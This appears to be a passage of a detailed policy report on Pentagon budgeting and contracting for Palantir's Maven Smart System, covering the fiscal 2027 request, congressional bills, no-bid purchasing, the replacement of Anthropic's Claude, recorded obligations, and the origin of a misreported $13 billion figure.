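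The loss of $350 billion could also put pressure on the discretionary budget. Pentagon leaders would have to decide which of the affected programs to fund with money meant for others, and a budget line that had just grown by $1.5 billion would be an obvious source.

### Whether the $2.3 billion covers one year or five

The $2.3 billion that CSIS and others cite is the Pentagon's combined request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, as listed in the Overview. The Joint Fires Network gives regional commanders a shared picture of targets and helps them decide which service's weapons to use against each one, according to HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*.

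The Pentagon's budget Overview lists the $2.3 billion among the amounts that make up the fiscal 2027 request. In the same list, officials labeled AI Arsenal a "multi-year" investment but did not apply that label to MSS or the Joint Fires Network. A news report carried by ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* is therefore wrong to spread the money "over the next five years".

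The R-1 list shows more clearly that the $2.3 billion is a request for one year. For fiscal 2027 alone, it contains $2,109.9 million for line 169 and $35.0 million for the Joint Fires Network, or $2,144.9 million together. If the $2.3 billion had to last five years, only about $155 million would remain for the last four, but the Pentagon plans to spend more than $1.9 billion in each of those years on Mission Command Applications alone.

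The error makes the increase look much smaller than it is. The same report compares the $2.3 billion with "nearly $1.3 billion through 2029," which is the ceiling of the main MSS contract rather than a budget, and calls the difference a notable increase. The request is about 77 percent higher than that ceiling. Measured properly, against the previous year's budget, line 169 would almost quadruple.

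The two lines in the R-1 list still fall about $155 million short of $2.3 billion. Rounding can explain up to $50 million of the gap, so at least $105 million must come from elsewhere in the budget. The Overview doesn't break down the $2.3 billion, but some of the gap could be operating money for MSS or money the services set aside for the Joint Fires Network.

Either way, the Joint Fires Network's own line accounts for only a small part of the total. Its $35 million is up from $20.1 million in fiscal 2026, half of which came from the reconciliation law. The two systems also overlap. HigherGov notes that line 169 has paid for a shared data layer that the Joint Fires Network uses. The $2.3 billion is a fair measure of what the Pentagon wants to spend on this group of command software in 2027, but it is too high as a price for MSS alone because it includes the Joint Fires Network, other companies'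 applications and the other projects in line 169.

### The defense policy bills

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) lists an amount for each program, but the Pentagon treats it more as policy guidance than as funding, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 NDAA Highlights*.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA on June 5, 2026, by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own six days later, 18 to 9. Both versions would authorize the full discretionary total that the president requested, about 28 percent more than Congress authorized for fiscal 2026, according to *FY2027 NDAA* from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. In July the full House passed its annual defense bill, which would also rename the department.

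The committees supported the total but may not have accepted the request for MSS. Each bill sets a separate amount for line 169 in its table of research programs, section 4201, and a committee can move money from one program to another without changing the total.

Both committees cut requests for other communications and command systems, so neither was automatically approving large requests for command technology. The House committee cut $360 million from the Army's $1.29 billion request for command-and-control infrastructure and $460 million from its $1.58 billion request for the networks that carry command data, according to the bill's text on Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. It gave no reason beyond "program decrease". The Senate committee cut $100 million from the White House Communications Agency for "unjustified growth", according to Bill Sponsor's text of the Senate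 version. It left the Army's $488.4 million request for command-and-control applications untouched, which suggests it did not object to such software in principle.

Authorizing $2.11 billion for line 169 would not by itself let the Pentagon spend the money, because section 4001 of the House bill makes every amount in the tables "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also would not entitle Palantir to any of the money, because the same section requires officials to use competitive or merit-based procedures when they commit money to a particular company on the basis of those amounts.

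### The defense spending bill

The House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2027 defense spending bill, released in June, contains $221 billion for research and development, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release 1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). That is about $2 billion more than the Pentagon's discretionary request for research, so the committee did not have to cut line 169 to fit a smaller research budget. It could still have moved money from that line to programs it preferred.

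The committee approved the bill in late June by 34 votes to 27, along party lines, MeriTalk reported. Its discretionary total is $1.072 trillion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. This is less than the Pentagon's $1.1 trillion request, but Congress funds military construction in another bill, so the two totals don't cover the same things and the difference doesn't show how the committee treated MSS.

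The bill, H.R. 9495, then went on the calendar for a vote by the full House, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9495 (119th) Congressional Activities*. JED, a trade journal on electronic warfare, reported in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) that as of July 1 it was unclear when that vote would take place, and that the Senate had made less progress. It added that most experts expected Congress to miss the September 30 deadline and pass a continuing resolution lasting until after the November elections.

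Democrats objected mainly to the size of the defense budget. Betty McCollum, the top Democrat on the House defense appropriations subcommittee, called the total an "unprecedented sum" that came at the expense of areas such as education. Her objection was not about Maven, but it could affect the program's funding because spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, more than Republicans hold. A compromise with Democrats could lower the defense total, and negotiators would have to find programs to cut.

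When the House committee approved the spending bill, members were still debating whether to rely on a planned $350 billion reconciliation bill for so much of the Pentagon's budget.

By September 3 Congress had passed neither the NDAA nor the defense appropriations act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). CRS also found that the House Appropriations Committee had proposed $3.2 billion less in discretionary funding for selected weapon systems than the Pentagon requested, but that figure can't be applied to a software line.

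There is less evidence about the months since then. In late October a Pentagon spokesman was still urging Congress to put the department's new name into law, which suggests that the House's version of the NDAA had not been enacted. The spokesman's appeal is not evidence about the spending bill. Until Congress passes a full-year appropriation for fiscal 2027, the $2.11 billion for line 169 remains a request.

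### What the Pentagon can spend in the meantime

If Congress passed the continuing resolution that experts expected, the Pentagon could spend at roughly the previous year's rate. Line 169 received $293.6 million in discretionary money for fiscal 2026, or about $24 million a month, compared with the $176 million a month requested for fiscal 2027. At the lower rate, the Pentagon could keep MSS running but could not pay for the planned expansion. Continuing resolutions also usually ban new projects, which might delay the Virtual Joint Operations Center if officials treated it as new.

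The monthly figure is only a guide, because a continuing resolution normally limits spending for a whole account, so the Pentagon has some freedom to spend more on one program and less on another. Congress can also write exceptions for particular programs into the resolution.

The Pentagon can also use money left over from fiscal 2026. Congress provided $35.0 billion for the Defense-Wide research account in a law signed on February 3, 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*. The Office of Management and Budget (2026), which releases appropriated money to agencies, lists the account as covering fiscal years 2026 and 2027. The Pentagon can therefore commit any unused part of line 169's $293.6 million until September 30, 2027, even if Congress passes no continuing resolution. It also needs no new appropriation to use what remains of the $275 million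 from the reconciliation law.

Commands that already have MSS are unlikely to lose it because of a late budget. CDAO's largest order runs until May 2029, and the Pentagon has already committed money to it. The services can also pay for access from their own accounts. The Marine Corps' new license took effect on October 1, the first day of fiscal 2027, so at least one service expanded its use of MSS without waiting for the increase in line 169.

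A long delay would mostly affect the schedule. The fiscal 2026 appropriation became law four months into the fiscal year. If the fiscal 2027 bill took as long, the Pentagon would get the money in February 2027, about when its next budget request is due. Officials would then be asking for another $1.9 billion or more before spending much of the first $2 billion, and Congress would have little evidence of what the expansion had achieved.

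## Objections to the way Maven is bought, and the August 2026 Palantir memo

The Pentagon is asking Congress to fund a large expansion of a product only Palantir sells. Critics object that the Pentagon seldom makes the company compete and would struggle to stop using its product. Separately, auditors have found that the Pentagon lacked measurable goals for CJADC2, the effort MSS is meant to advance. In August 2026, a memo titled "Funding Palantir" renewed the argument over competition, although its stated purpose was munitions production rather than Maven.

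### Buying without rival bids

Palantir won a competition for the 2020 contract to develop MSS, but it was the only bidder for the main MSS contract in 2024 and for the Army agreement in 2025. Federal law requires competition by default, with exceptions that include urgency, critical follow-on work, national security and only one responsible source. A contracting officer who relies on an exception must justify it in writing and certify that the justification is accurate and complete, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*.

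HigherGov reports that the Army used the single-source exception in March 2026 to order one year of intelligence software and field support from Palantir for up to $38.7 million. The order's description doesn't mention Maven, but the Army cited the same exception when it bought MSS licenses in 2023. Rivals have a chance only if an office first describes the job it needs done and asks who can do it, instead of starting from Palantir's licenses.

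Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal contract obligations since 2024, about half of it through contracts awarded without competition, according to figures from the data company GovTribe in Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. Such contracts made up 14.8 percent of all federal awards in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6 percent a year earlier. Palantir's share is more than three times the government-wide share, but the comparison is rough because the government-wide percentages may count contracts rather than dollars.

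The GovTribe figures also cover every federal agency, including an Agriculture Department program for farmers' records, so they don't show what share of MSS spending was awarded without competition. The term "no-compete" also covers different situations. The 2024 MSS contract was a follow-on to a prototype, while an office that buys from Palantir for the first time without considering other vendors has a weaker case for skipping competition.

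One reply to the objection is that competition takes time. In 2025 an Army official defended the higher MSS ceiling by saying it would let the military get licenses faster. Speed is a good reason to skip bidding for an urgent purchase, such as a new data feed in wartime, but a weaker reason to skip it for CDAO's largest MSS order, which the office placed three months before the war with Iran and which runs until 2029. CDAO could have bought a year of licenses and used that year to test the market.

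Officials also point to savings from consolidation. The Army expects its enterprise contracts, including Palantir's, to save up to $5.3 billion in total, and Stanley says MSS has replaced several older systems. Even if both claims are right, the comparison is with the Pentagon's own scattered purchases. Without a second bid, the Pentagon can't tell whether a competitor would have charged less than Palantir.

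The third reply is that other companies can sell software that runs on MSS. CSIS describes two examples that Palantir published in March 2026. In one, an outside company's AI system detected objects and sent the results to MSS, where users could ask questions about them in plain English. In the other, detections from drone sensors went to MSS, and an AI assistant suggested what to do next. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told investors that Maven had more than 25,000 active "builders". Some of them may be soldiers who make their own tools rather than outside companies.

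These connections let the Pentagon choose among suppliers of detection models and other applications, but they do not create competition for the platform itself, because each application that depends on MSS makes the platform harder to replace. Outside developers also have to work through infrastructure run by Palantir, which sells its own applications.

Palantir itself has filed a protest over being shut out of a Pentagon program, a data system called MARS that the Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years developing, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Palantir argues that the agency is wasting money and breaking the law by building the system from scratch, with unreliable results, and refusing to consider a commercial product. The agency answers that MARS is mostly commercial software, which it assembled in a modular design.

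That dispute matters for Maven because a modular system is the main alternative to buying a whole platform from one company. If Palantir is right about MARS, the alternative can be slow and expensive, which supports the Pentagon's decision to buy MSS. But Palantir also demands that the agency consider other products, and critics demand the same of the offices that buy MSS.

### What it took to remove Claude

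In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove the technology of one supplier, Anthropic, from MSS. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude on those networks, and CSIS found that Claude powered the language features of MSS.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On March 6, three days after Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, or by September 2, according to a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

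Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people familiar with MSS who said that many of its prompts and workflows depended on Claude. One of them expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude. The reporters, Jeans and Stone, could not determine how long this would take.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that installing a new model was simple, but that replacing each connection to Claude, getting security approval for the new model and retraining users were slow. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said software changes at the Pentagon could be "excruciating" and that installing even Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months."

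MSS moved off Anthropic's models fairly quickly. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he meant at least two months, MSS took about four months or less. He said the transition across all classified systems was about 90 percent complete, eight days after the deadline. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

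Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Sankar said on October 11 that replacing Anthropic's AI had not affected operations. The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

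Both men have reasons to describe the change as a success. Michael led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells the platform. Neither said what the work cost. Palantir may have absorbed some of the expense under its existing fixed-price orders, but it could try to recover that money by charging more for later ones.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on any single model, because the leading model can change within weeks. The Pentagon has applied this lesson to the models in MSS but not to the platform. Sankar advertises the ability to "switch out models" as a strength of Palantir's product. This ability protects the Pentagon from a dispute with any one AI company, but also gives the Pentagon another reason to stay with Palantir, whose software connects all the models to military data.

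Replacing Palantir would be much harder than replacing Claude. Palantir kept the map, data connections and user accounts in place while it changed the models behind them. A successor to Palantir would have to supply all of these. In 2023, when MSS had far fewer users, the Army estimated that developing a substitute would take several years. The Pentagon could keep paying for MSS while it built the replacement, but the Claude transition suggests that even a partial change, made by the platform's owner, takes months.

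Anthropic's court cases have had mixed results because the Pentagon acted under two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, so the Pentagon can continue to bar Claude from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

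Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would let Palantir offer Claude in MSS again but would not oblige the Pentagon to use it.

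### Planning and testing

In its April 2025 report on CJADC2, GAO found that after six years the military services were pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals". It warned that the services, if they delivered results at all, would probably do so more slowly and less efficiently than they could. According to CSIS, GAO also found that the services duplicated one another's efforts, that rules restricted data sharing, and that officials knew too little about the lessons of earlier experiments. GAO made three recommendations, including that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide the work.

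GAO's findings matter for Maven because the Pentagon uses CJADC2 to justify the $2.11 billion it requested for the budget line that funds MSS. If the Pentagon has no measurable goals for CJADC2, Congress can't judge how much progress that money would buy. GAO was reviewing CJADC2 as a whole, so its findings do not show that MSS works badly or costs too much.

The Pentagon could argue that MSS solves part of the problem, since all the combatant commands now use one platform instead of building their own. Feinberg also ordered a CJADC2 plan in March 2026 and asked whether the effort needed a single manager. Both steps address weaknesses that GAO identified. But the Pentagon has not announced that it approved a plan, and the figure it cites most often, the number of MSS users, measures how widely the software has spread rather than whether it helps commanders make better decisions.

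The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed another part of CJADC2 in July 2025. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), released with redactions, examined how well the department had modernized information sharing with its partners, one of five lines of effort in the CJADC2 strategy. Like the GAO report, it was not an audit of Maven, so it can't show whether the Pentagon pays a fair price for MSS or how often the software makes mistakes.

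Without such an audit, the public has to rely on estimates from people who build or use the system, and these vary widely. CSIS estimates a tenfold increase in the number of targets the military could strike in a day. An anonymous NGA official told Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. If the two effects multiply, targeting would be 50 times faster.

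Sankar's estimate is far higher. He said in October that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person could now do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, the work would have fallen from 4,000 hours to four, a thousandfold reduction. That would leave about 14 seconds per strike, too little time to investigate a target and check the civilian risk, so Sankar may have been counting only the final assembly of a plan. He argued that targeting is a process and that AI does not pick the targets. An auditor testing his estimate would need to know which steps he counted and who did the rest.

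The change of models makes independent testing more important. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too readily), worried that the risk would rise slightly early in the transition, because users who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would face a model that made different ones. Sankar's assurance that the switch had no operational impact does not resolve this concern. That would require comparing each model's error rates on the same tasks before and after the change.

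### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On August 4, 2026, Feinberg signed a one-page memo with the subject "Funding Palantir". He directed the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services through March 31, 2027", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. He also told them to work with the military departments to find funding options for April 2027 through December 31, 2028.

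Feinberg's stated purpose was to improve the production and maintenance of "critical munitions and delivery vehicles". He wrote that Palantir's work was helping the department and its main contractors understand the causes of delays. The passages reporters have published do not mention Maven, and Feinberg did not name the products he wanted to fund. Palantir sells other software that fits this purpose better than MSS, including Warp Speed, a system for running factories.

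The $243.9 million therefore doesn't belong in a count of Maven spending. It is easily mistaken for Maven money because the Pentagon planned to spend a similar sum, more than $240 million, on Mission Command Applications in fiscal 2026. The subjects also partly overlap. Stanley wants MSS to use supply data from manufacturers, so information that Palantir gathers for the munitions work could one day be useful in Maven.

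The memo is also not a contract. "Up to" sets a maximum, and officials still had to find the money and place an order. Defense One nevertheless called the memo a "pledge to pay" Palantir and wrote in its headline that the Pentagon had handed the company the work. If officials committed the full amount over the eight months, that would average about $31 million a month, more than twice the average rate of orders under the main MSS contract.

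Accounts differ on whether the memo was final. DefenseScoop, which saw it, reported that Feinberg had issued it. The Next Web called it a draft, citing The Register, whose source did not know whether a deal had been completed. Defense One gives December 28, 2028, as the end of the later funding period, but the passage DefenseScoop quoted gives December 31.

Critics focused on the memo's lack of justification for buying from Palantir without competition. Feinberg named the company but cited no contract and none of the exceptions that would allow officials to skip bidding. The Next Web reported that Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight said the memo might be only a request for ideas from subordinates. But he thought the omission of the legal requirement for competition suggested that officials either did not know about it or saw no need to repeat it.

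A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department "routinely issues similar funding and planning memos" for many companies. The official linked the memo to Business Operators for National Defense, a program begun in February 2026 that places private-sector executives in the Pentagon's purchasing system to speed up weapons production. The official declined to give DefenseScoop examples of similar memos about other companies.

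The reply may be accurate, but it addresses only part of the objection. If Feinberg has sent similar memos about other suppliers, he was not singling out Palantir. But the Pentagon would still need a legal reason to buy from each of them without competition, and the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir does not remove that requirement.

The memo also drew attention to officials' financial interests. Feinberg's disclosures do not list Palantir stock, and his former firm, Cerberus Capital Management, does not appear to own any, The Next Web reported. President Trump's 2025 disclosure lists a Palantir holding of at least $1 million, and at least 100 administration officials have invested in the company, according to ProPublica's database. None of this shows that anyone's investments influenced the memo. If the Pentagon places a no-bid order, the contracting officer will have to give the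 legal reason for choosing Palantir in a written justification.

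## How much has been spent, and where the $13 billion figure comes from

By the spring of 2026, the Pentagon had obligated at least $634.8 million on orders for MSS under the three main contracts it has used since 2024. The widely repeated claim that $13 billion has been invested in the system, about 20 times as much, comes from a March 2026 headline on Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. The article itself contains no such sum for Maven. The headline writer probably misplaced the decimal point in the $1.3 billion contract ceiling, or thought a $13.4 billion request for drones and other autonomous systems was for Maven.

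### Obligations to date

Obligations are the closest public measure of spending on MSS. They appear in the federal database USASpending.gov, and several websites copy its entries. The table includes only orders whose descriptions name MSS.

| Contract | Ceiling | Obligated on MSS orders | As of | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main MSS contract, May 2024 | $1.275 billion | $292.7 million | September 2025 | 23% |
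| Contract for the military services, September 2024 | $99.8 million | $70.7 million | September 2025 | 71% |
| Army enterprise agreement, July 2025 | $10 billion, for all Palantir products | $271.4 million | Spring 2026 | 3% |
| Total | | $634.8 million | | |

The amounts for the two 2024 contracts come from Voidly, which lists one large order under each and dates the last action on both to September 15, 2025. CDAO's order accounts for nearly all of the money under the Army agreement. The Pentagon had obligated $270.1 million on that order by March 24, 2026, according to Voidly's *CONT_AWD_W9128Z26FA001_9700_W519TC25D0039_9700* (2026). The rest is the $188,093 support order for Fort Knox and $1.1 million that the Army had obligated on its $3.2 million order of January 2026, which HigherGov lists.

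HigherGov gives two figures for the amount obligated on the main contract. One is $328.9 million, and the other is $292.7 million, with $328.9 million listed as the value of the orders. The lower figure is the right one for this table because it matches the federal record and is 23 percent of the ceiling, the share HigherGov lists as used. HigherGov calls the $36.2 million difference the contract's backlog.

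Old database pages can also understate the total. Federal Compass' *W911QX24D0026* lists an early figure of $20 million for one of the other two contracts, and HigherGov lists $13.8 million for the other. Adding these to the $292.7 million would give about $327 million, roughly half the later total.

CDAO's two orders, which bought MSS for the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, make up 89 percent of the $634.8 million in recorded Pentagon spending on the system. The services' own contract makes up 11 percent, and the two small Army orders almost none of it.

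The total is the amount committed, not the amount Palantir has received. CDAO's order under the Army agreement runs until May 2029, so some of the $270.1 million may pay for licenses that Palantir has yet to provide. The federal records used here do not include the invoices paid.

### What the records miss

Public contract totals cover only unclassified obligations, and the Pentagon withholds its data for 90 days for national security reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Voidly retrieved its copies of the data on June 7, 2026, so they may be missing orders placed that spring, during and after the heaviest bombing of Iran.

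They leave out everything after the spring, including the Marine Corps' new license of October 2026. Spending has probably risen since the spring, but we can't tell by how much from the $634.8 million.

Classified purchases, such as those NGA makes from the intelligence budget, are harder to account for because no later data release will include them. The table also omits NGA's $28 million contract with Palantir. It omits the $33 million agreement of May 2024 because that sum is a limit, not a recorded obligation. According to ISS Tracker, Palantir also has Maven contracts with NGA and software licensing contracts across the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force.

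Some unclassified orders are public but don't name the product. The Army had obligated $52.0 million on Forces Command's order by December 19, 2025, according to Voidly's *CONT_AWD_W519TC25F0331_9700_W519TC25D0039_9700*. HigherGov lists $62.7 million in obligations for the Navy's "Operational Level" licenses, while Voidly's copy lists $56 million. If both orders were entirely for MSS, they would raise the total to about $750 million.

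A higher estimate would count every order that these databases list under the Army agreement as a purchase of MSS. That is certainly too high, because it includes the Army's Vantage data system. For the same Vantage order, HigherGov lists $68.9 million in obligations and Federal Compass lists $21.2 million. Taking the larger figure wherever the databases differ brings the total for the three contracts to about $910 million. Classified spending would have to be more than 13 times that amount to bring the total to $13 billion.

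Defense One, using GovTribe's data, reported that the whole federal government had obligated $3.2 billion to Palantir since 2024. The known MSS orders equal about a fifth of that total. The true share may be higher, because the GovTribe data extends several months past the MSS records. Even if all $3.2 billion had gone to Maven, it would equal only about a quarter of the $13 billion.

Palantir's revenue suggests that public records miss some of its federal work. The company reported $809 million in revenue from federal contracts in the second quarter of 2026, up 90 percent from a year earlier, which implies about $426 million in the second quarter of 2025. That quarter falls near the middle of the period GovTribe covers, but obligations over the whole period averaged only about $305 million a quarter. Classified contracts, subcontracts, or work under obligations from before 2024 could explain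 the gap. It is unknown how much of the missing work, if any, concerned Maven.

### The March 2026 headline

After Reuters's March 20 report on Feinberg's memo, Tom's Hardware published *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The site claimed in the headline that the "platform's investment grows to $13 billion from $480 million in 2024". In the subheading, it put the Pentagon's spending on AI at $13.4 billion "this year alone".

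The article itself gives four sums:

- $480 million for the first Maven contract, in May 2024
- $1.3 billion for the contract's ceiling after the increase of May 2025
- $10 billion for the Army agreement of July 2025
- $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy across the whole military in fiscal 2026

Tom's Hardware did not repeat or explain the $13 billion in the text, and a heading halfway down the page used a different end point, "$480 million to $10 billion in 14 months". A reader could thus get three growth figures for the same system: 27-fold from the headline, 21-fold from the heading, and 2.7-fold from the two ceilings of the Maven contract, which are the only pair of amounts that measure the same thing.

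The $13 billion figure does not come from the Reuters report. In the version republished by The Business Standard, Reuters described a 2024 contract worth up to $480 million and a ceiling of $1.3 billion from May 2025.

"Investment" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a contract ceiling, a budget or money already committed. The $13 billion figure is wrong for Maven in each sense. No Maven contract has a ceiling of $13 billion, and the Pentagon has not published a Maven budget that large and has committed far less.

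### Testing the possible origins

Four known sums are close enough to $13 billion to be worth checking as possible sources of the figure. A good candidate has to round to $13 billion and have been public when Tom's Hardware published the article.

| Possible origin | Result | Rounds to $13 billion? | Public in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 billion Maven ceiling with the decimal point misplaced | $13 billion | Yes | Yes |
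| Fiscal 2026 request for military AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Maven and Army ceilings added together | $11.3 billion | No | Yes |
| Five-year budget plan for the program that funds MSS | About $10 billion | No | No |

The $13 billion figure may be $1.3 billion with a misplaced decimal point. That would explain why the headline starts from $480 million. Reuters had reported the same 2024 figure alongside the $1.3 billion ceiling, so the headline would be comparing the old ceiling with the new one. However, Tom's Hardware gave the $1.3 billion figure correctly in the text and treated $10 billion as the end point in its own heading.

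The $13.4 billion AI and autonomy request rounds to $13 billion and appeared directly under the headline, so whoever wrote the top of the article could have attributed it to Maven by mistake. This explains the comparison with $480 million less well, because the two sums measure different things.

Very little of the $13.4 billion request could have been for Maven. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) describes it as money for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" in the air, on land and at sea. Tom's Hardware, citing the trade publication MeriTalk, breaks down most of it: $9.4 billion for unmanned aircraft, $1.7 billion for maritime systems and $1.2 billion for supporting AI software. Aircraft make up 70 percent of the request and software 9 percent. The software money did not all go to MSS, and even the full $1.2 billion would have been less than the Maven contract's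 ceiling.

The subheading was also wrong about the $13.4 billion. The Pentagon published that figure in July 2025 as part of a request to Congress, so it was not a record of what the Pentagon was spending in March 2026. The Pentagon planned to spend about $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the program that pays for MSS licenses, less than 2 percent of $13.4 billion.

The main Maven contract and the Army agreement have a combined ceiling of $11.275 billion. Adding the services' contract brings the total to $11.375 billion, and adding the $33 million agreement for other developers' software brings it to $11.41 billion. Counting the original $480 million separately, although the main contract's $1.275 billion ceiling already includes it, would bring the total to $11.89 billion, which rounds to $12 billion. The total would need at least another $600 million to round to $13 billion, and no other amount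 in the article makes up that difference unless it includes the $13.4 billion itself.

The Pentagon's five-year budget plan for Mission Command Applications can't be the source of the $13 billion figure. The budget numbers in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* add up to at least $9.6 billion for 2027 to 2031. Even with generous rounding, and with the planned spending for 2025 and 2026 included, the total stays below $10.5 billion. The Pentagon also released the plan on April 21, about a month after the article that reported the $13 billion.

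The two remaining explanations are a decimal-point error and confusion with the $13.4 billion AI request. Confusion with the AI request seems slightly more likely because that number appeared in the next line, but a decimal-point error fits the headline's wording better. Both could have contributed if an editor who had just read "$13.4 billion" failed to notice that "$13 billion" was wrong for Maven. All of this is inference. Only Tom's Hardware could settle the matter, and it does not explain the figure in its article.

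### Why adding the ceilings misleads

The $11.3 billion total is a poor substitute for the $13 billion figure, although both ceilings in it are real. Most of it comes from the $10 billion Army agreement, which covers far more than Maven. For example, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a four-month, $2.1 million order under the agreement in March 2026, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-80MSFC26F0010*. Counting the full $10 billion as Maven money would wrongly include that order as military targeting software.

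Some journalists have done so with the whole ceiling. Barrientos wrote in *Pentagon Locks in Palantir's AI as Core Military Infrastructure* that Maven had gained "protected budget status worth $10B". That figure matches the ceiling the Army set for its agreement seven months before Feinberg's memo.

Part of the $10 billion ceiling also replaces earlier business, because the agreement absorbed existing contracts. An Army office that used to buy Vantage under its own contract and now buys it through the agreement is not necessarily spending more. Treating the full ceiling as growth would count those old purchases as new ones.

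The two ceilings overlap for Maven. If CDAO needed $200 million of additional MSS licenses in 2027, for example, it could order them under either the 2024 contract or the Army agreement. It would pay only once, but both ceilings have room for the order, so their sum includes the $200 million twice.

This has already happened on a larger scale, when CDAO placed its second big order under the Army agreement even though it could still order another $946 million under the 2024 contract. Analysts at the investment firm William Blair wrote in April 2026 that Maven funding was likely part of the $10 billion agreement, ISS Tracker reports.

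The contracts also last for different periods, five years for the main Maven contract and ten for the Army agreement. Spread evenly, the current Maven ceiling is $255 million a year, and the Army ceiling is $1 billion a year for all of Palantir's products. Comparing $480 million with $11.3 billion therefore means comparing five years of one product with more than eleven years, from May 2024 to July 2035, in which the Pentagon and others can buy many products.

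Orders under the Army agreement have been far below $1 billion a year. Those listed by HigherGov, Federal Compass, Voidly and Govly totaled roughly $500 million by the spring of 2026, about 5 percent of the ceiling. Just over half of that was for orders that name MSS.

### Purchases by other governments

Other governments buy Palantir's military software with their own money. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on December 4 that Poland had given the company a $300 million military contract. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

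These deals matter for Palantir's revenue and for how widely allies share the same software, but they aren't Pentagon spending. They also don't explain the $13 billion figure. Poland's contract came almost nine months after the headline, and adding its $300 million to the combined ceilings would bring the total to only about $11.6 billion.

### How much each measure has grown

Ceilings, obligations and budgets have grown at different rates, so a growth figure is meaningful only if its starting and ending amounts use the same measure. The budget rows below cover Mission Command Applications, which also pays for software other than MSS.

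| Measure | Earlier amount | Later amount | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of the main MSS contract | $480 million (May 2024) | $1.275 billion (May 2025) | 2.7-fold |
| Total obligations on orders naming MSS | $363.3 million (September 2025) | $634.8 million (spring 2026) | 1.7-fold |
| Planned annual budget | $103 million (fiscal 2025) | $240 million (fiscal 2026) | 2.3-fold |
| Planned budget compared with the next request | $240 million (fiscal 2026) | $2 billion (fiscal 2027) | More than eightfold |

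The contract ceiling is the most reliable of these figures because the Pentagon announced both amounts. It should also replace the headline's claim, which started from the same $480 million.

Almost all of the $271.4 million increase in obligations came from CDAO's November 2025 order, which runs for three and a half years. The Pentagon did not start using MSS 1.7 times as much in those months, and a monthly spending rate calculated from the two totals would mostly reflect when CDAO signed a contract.

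The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request for Maven is about 19 times what it planned for fiscal 2025. No other sound comparison comes as close to the 27-fold growth in the Tom's Hardware headline, but the Pentagon published the request a month after the headline, and spending would grow that much only if Congress appropriated the full $2 billion.
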